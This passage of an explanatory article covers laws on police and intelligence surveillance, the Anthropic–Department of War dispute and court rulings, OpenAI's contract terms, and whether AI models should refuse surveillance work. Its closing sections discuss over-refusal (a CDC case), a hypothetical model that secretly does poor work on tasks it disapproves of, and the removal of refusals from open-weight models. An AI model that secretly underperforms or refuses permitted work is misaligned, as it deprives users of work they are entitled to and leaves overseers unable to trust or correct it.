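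Searches of recorded footage face looser rules. Police generally need permission within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from evidence such as a camera image. This part of the act was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. The proposal left the ban on live recognition in force.

The AI Act's largest gap is that it doesn't apply to systems used only for national security or defence, so an intelligence agency could use tools that are forbidden to the police. Article 5 also doesn't mention software that reads messages or transcribes conversations. If a European government tried Amodei's experiment on street corners, the main obstacles would be older privacy laws and the courts. The EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled that governments can't make phone companies keep everyone's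 call and location records as a routine measure against crime. It has allowed this for limited periods when a country faces a serious threat to national security. The American cases are mostly about who may look at data rather than whether it may be stockpiled.

### Britain's rules come after its cameras

Britain has no law specifically about police use of facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers to prevent crime, together with data protection law, human rights law and their own policies.

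The Court of Appeal has ruled once on police use of facial recognition, in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. The court ruled in his favour because the force's policy left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The judges didn't object to the technology itself, and police forces responded by writing more detailed policies.

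Britain is stricter than the United States about bought data in one respect. A 2016 law requires its intelligence agencies to get a warrant to keep and examine large sets of personal data, mostly about people of no interest to them, even if they bought the data legally. A minister signs the warrant and a senior judge has to approve it. In 2024 Parliament loosened the requirement for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which gives officials some room to decide what people expect. The requirement doesn't apply to the police.

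In December 2025 the government began a consultation on a new law for facial recognition and similar technology. It asked when police should be allowed to use these systems, who should have to approve their use and whether a single regulator should supervise them. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, ministers announced that the number of police vans with live facial recognition would rise from 10 to 50.

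## Can AI developers prevent it by refusing?

Most governments rent the best AI models from a few companies, and those companies can ban anyone from using their models for mass surveillance, even where the law allows it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop such a ban for the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. By September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

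### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years the department did not treat these bans as a security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

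That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was too unreliable to choose targets without a human. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

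Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include the clause. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which he said let the government force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

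The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic "hostile". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

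### The government's case

Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. People who like Anthropic's bans might dislike another company's. If a supplier may forbid lawful surveillance, it could also forbid the army from using its software to help an ally the supplier disapproves of.

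The government also feared that Anthropic's limits could hamper the military in a crisis. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

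A third difficulty is that "mass surveillance" has no precise boundary. An officer searching a large set of phone records for a terrorist cell may not know whether the search counts as mass surveillance, and has no time to find out. The government argued that buying from another company would not have solved this, because contractors had built Claude into their own products.

The argument about a crisis is the weaker one. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that, once the company has delivered a model for the department's systems, it cannot see the requests, change the model or switch it off. Government lawyers then said their main worry was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Any AI supplier could do that, and the lawyers conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals.

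The democratic argument is better, but it assumes that "lawful" means something elected representatives have approved. Congress has neither approved nor forbidden the use of AI to combine purchased location records on millions of Americans. The department's own lawyers also make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret. Still, a gap in the law doesn't by itself give a company the authority to set the rules for everyone. Anthropic did not claim that authority, and it accepted that the department could buy from somebody else.

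### Why two courts disagreed

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Challenges under the other law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one.

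The law Lin had to interpret covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military computer system. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The law before the D.C. Circuit, passed in 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, the law covered Anthropic because the company shapes Claude through training and limits its uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over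 Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off, but this did not reassure the court, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would train each of them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate deception, and that the law doesn't apply to the "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. The majority's definition does seem to cover much ordinary business. For example, a company whose software stops working when too many people log in is also controlling a product to disallow something.

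| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Acting without advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless, or justified by urgency |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

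The different laws explain the first two rows, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. They don't explain the third row, where the courts drew opposite conclusions about the same events. Lin pointed out that Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion.

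The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain. It can't enforce Hegseth's wider order to contractors, which its lawyers conceded had no legal basis. Lin's ruling also stops several civilian agencies from carrying out the president's order.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the petition says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,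 2026).

Neither court doubted that the government may choose its suppliers, but they disagreed about how much more it may do to a company that refuses. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic was trying to prove harm, but even a much smaller loss would give other suppliers a reason to agree. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

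### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's contract lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", but the company says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the relevant clauses.

The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with a list of existing laws and directives. This wording would allow monitoring under some constraint, and officials could argue that location records anyone can buy aren't private. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

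On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It adds that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

The clause's opening words could mean that it prohibits domestic surveillance, as the law also does, or that it prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the main sentence would add nothing to the law. The sentence about bought data supports the first reading, because American agencies believe they may lawfully buy such data without a warrant. That sentence is a real improvement, and it deals with the practice Amodei gave as his example when he refused.

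The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. As with the Section 702 data, a model's summary of a foreign suspect's messages would also include what Americans wrote to the suspect. Summaries for thousands of suspects could reveal a lot about people in the United States without anyone intending domestic surveillance.

The clause also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, a US person is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, so the clause generally wouldn't protect a foreign student in Boston or a migrant without papers.

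OpenAI says the department has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the service without a new agreement. This keeps the models away from some of the largest collections of intercepted messages. But the assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI has published, and another contract could end it. The agreement also doesn't restrict the FBI and the immigration agencies, which do much of the surveillance inside the country, because they belong to other departments.

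OpenAI has answered several of these objections. It says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. In response to the concern that the law could change, it says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support that, because they date the directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023) but don't say that later amendments to the surveillance laws are excluded.

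OpenAI's better answer is that it has safeguards beyond the wording of its contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and can update, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. It can also end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Anthropic's ban was clearer, but the company had no way of checking whether anyone obeyed it.

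It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff will see. A program that screens requests may not recognise that a harmless-looking request for a summary is part of a system that watches a whole city. Employees with security clearances can't tell the public about classified work, and their company has a financial reason to keep the customer.

OpenAI may also be less free to enforce its limits than it expects. The D.C. Circuit defined a supply chain risk as controlling a product so as to deny a function, and OpenAI would be doing that if its software blocked something the department considered lawful. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk.

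### Whom the other companies' promises protect

Google once made a broader promise. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

In February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. In the new principles, Google still promises to respect international law and human rights, but it doesn't name any kind of surveillance that it will refuse to support. Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil that December.

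In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200, the clearest case of a large supplier withdrawing technology because of surveillance of foreigners. Brad Smith said the company applied its rule against mass surveillance of civilians in every country. But MeriTalk reported that when Microsoft backed Anthropic in court in 2026, it cautioned specifically against *domestic* mass surveillance.

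| Document | What it rules out | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for the Department of War | Mass surveillance | Americans |
| OpenAI's agreement with the department | Intentional domestic surveillance | US persons and nationals |
| Anthropic's ordinary usage policy | Tracking people's location or communications without consent | Anyone, though some government customers have looser terms |
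| OpenAI's ordinary usage policy (October 2025) | Police use of real-time face recognition in public, among other things | Anyone |
| Google's AI principles since 2025 | Nothing specific on surveillance | Anyone, through a general promise on human rights |
| Microsoft's stated rule | Mass surveillance of civilians | Civilians in any country |

The first two documents leave out about 96 percent of the world's population. Amodei explicitly supports the use of Claude for lawful foreign intelligence. There is a reasonable case for treating foreign and domestic surveillance differently, since a government can arrest its own citizens more easily than people abroad and can use surveillance to stay in power. But that reasoning doesn't apply to people living under a foreign army's control, such as the Palestinians whom Unit 8200 recorded.

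The policies for ordinary customers protect more people, but the companies can change them whenever they like, as Google did with its pledge.

### What refusal can't stop

The military replaced Claude fairly quickly. On 10 September Michael said that all the work on Maven, which now runs on Palantir software, had moved to other models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish moving the rest by the end of the month, seven months after Anthropic refused. He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than either. Michael has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody disputes that the replacements are in use.

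The Pentagon has twice found replacements for AI developers in its Maven programme. Google gave up its part in 2018, and Palantir took over much of the work. Palantir's system later included Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and xAI replaced it.

Michael also said that relying on a single model was a mistake, with or without a dispute. The department now wants several suppliers, so the next company to refuse will probably have even less influence.

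A government can also run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's consent, and the developer will never know what it is used for. Chinese police forces say they already use DeepSeek this way. The best open models are not as good as the best commercial ones, but surveillance seldom needs the best. In the cheapest scheme for reading everything Americans say, a cheap model would do 99 percent of the work alone. Refusal by the leading companies would make more difference to tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as breaking into well-defended phones or guessing who secretly opposes the government. That difference would last only until another developer caught up.

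The companies that do set limits may not learn when a customer breaks them. The department's version of Claude rates requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the ratings. Microsoft learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was storing, although the recordings were on Microsoft's own servers. If an agency secretly used a model to track American protesters, the company that supplied it might not find out for years, if ever.

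Refusal still had some effect. It made a negotiation over contract terms public, and OpenAI's ban on using bought data came four days after Amodei complained about the issue. Public pressure probably contributed to the amendment, though OpenAI says only that it wanted to clarify its principles. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A refusal would be much harder to get around if the engineers at every leading company joined it, but that would also give a few thousand people far more power over an elected government.

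### Models that refuse for themselves

A company that can't see classified work could train the model itself to refuse. The model would then refuse even inside the government's own network, without the company monitoring it or anyone having to contact the company.

Anthropic already trains its general models in this direction. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a statement of how the model should behave and why, says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison addresses Amodei's worry that a ruler with obedient machines would no longer need willing people. If machines replace the officials who read the messages and compile the lists, a model that can refuse would preserve some of the protection their consciences provided.

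Such a model would sometimes refuse legitimate work and sometimes help with surveillance it was meant to refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Tracing the contacts of people with a dangerous infection can look much like tracking dissidents, and a model may have no way to check which it is doing. An agency can also divide a surveillance programme into thousands of small tasks, none of which looks objectionable. The imagined AI tax auditor, which sees only one file at a time, would have the same problem.

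A determined government could also remove the refusals. Researchers have repeatedly removed them from open-weight models with a little extra training. A closed model is harder to alter without its developer's help, so the government would need to pressure the developer or use another model.

In the Anthropic case, the government objected to this kind of training. Its lawyers argued that even if Anthropic had signed the contract, it could secretly train Claude to follow the company's own "moral and policy judgments". FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief that the US Constitution protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law would probably let the department exclude a model for refusing lawful work, whether or not the company had announced the refusals beforehand.

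The government is right to be suspicious of hidden refusals. A model that secretly did poor work whenever it disapproved of a task would be dangerous in a war, and nobody could hold it accountable. A company could also use the same technique to make a model loyal to the company's executives. Open refusals don't deserve the same suspicion, because the department tests each new version of Claude before using it and can reject one that won't do what it needs. Open refusals don't give the developer a veto as long as the department has another model it can use.

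If every leading model refused the same things, an elected government might be unable to carry out a policy that voters had chosen and courts had approved, because a few companies had trained their models in similar ways. A soldier can also refuse an order, but he can explain himself to a court and other soldiers may decide differently, whereas millions of copies of one model would mostly respond alike, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its response.

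How much of this power a model should have therefore depends on how narrow its refusals are and who wrote the rules for them. Refusing to compile a list of everyone who opposes the president is much easier to defend than refusing any work that a company considers unwise. Congress could take the choice away from the companies by banning AI surveillance of the whole population and requiring every supplier's models to follow the ban. Voters could change the ban later, which they can't do with a company's policy. Inspectors with access to classified systems would still have to check that no agency had retrained a model to ignore the ban.
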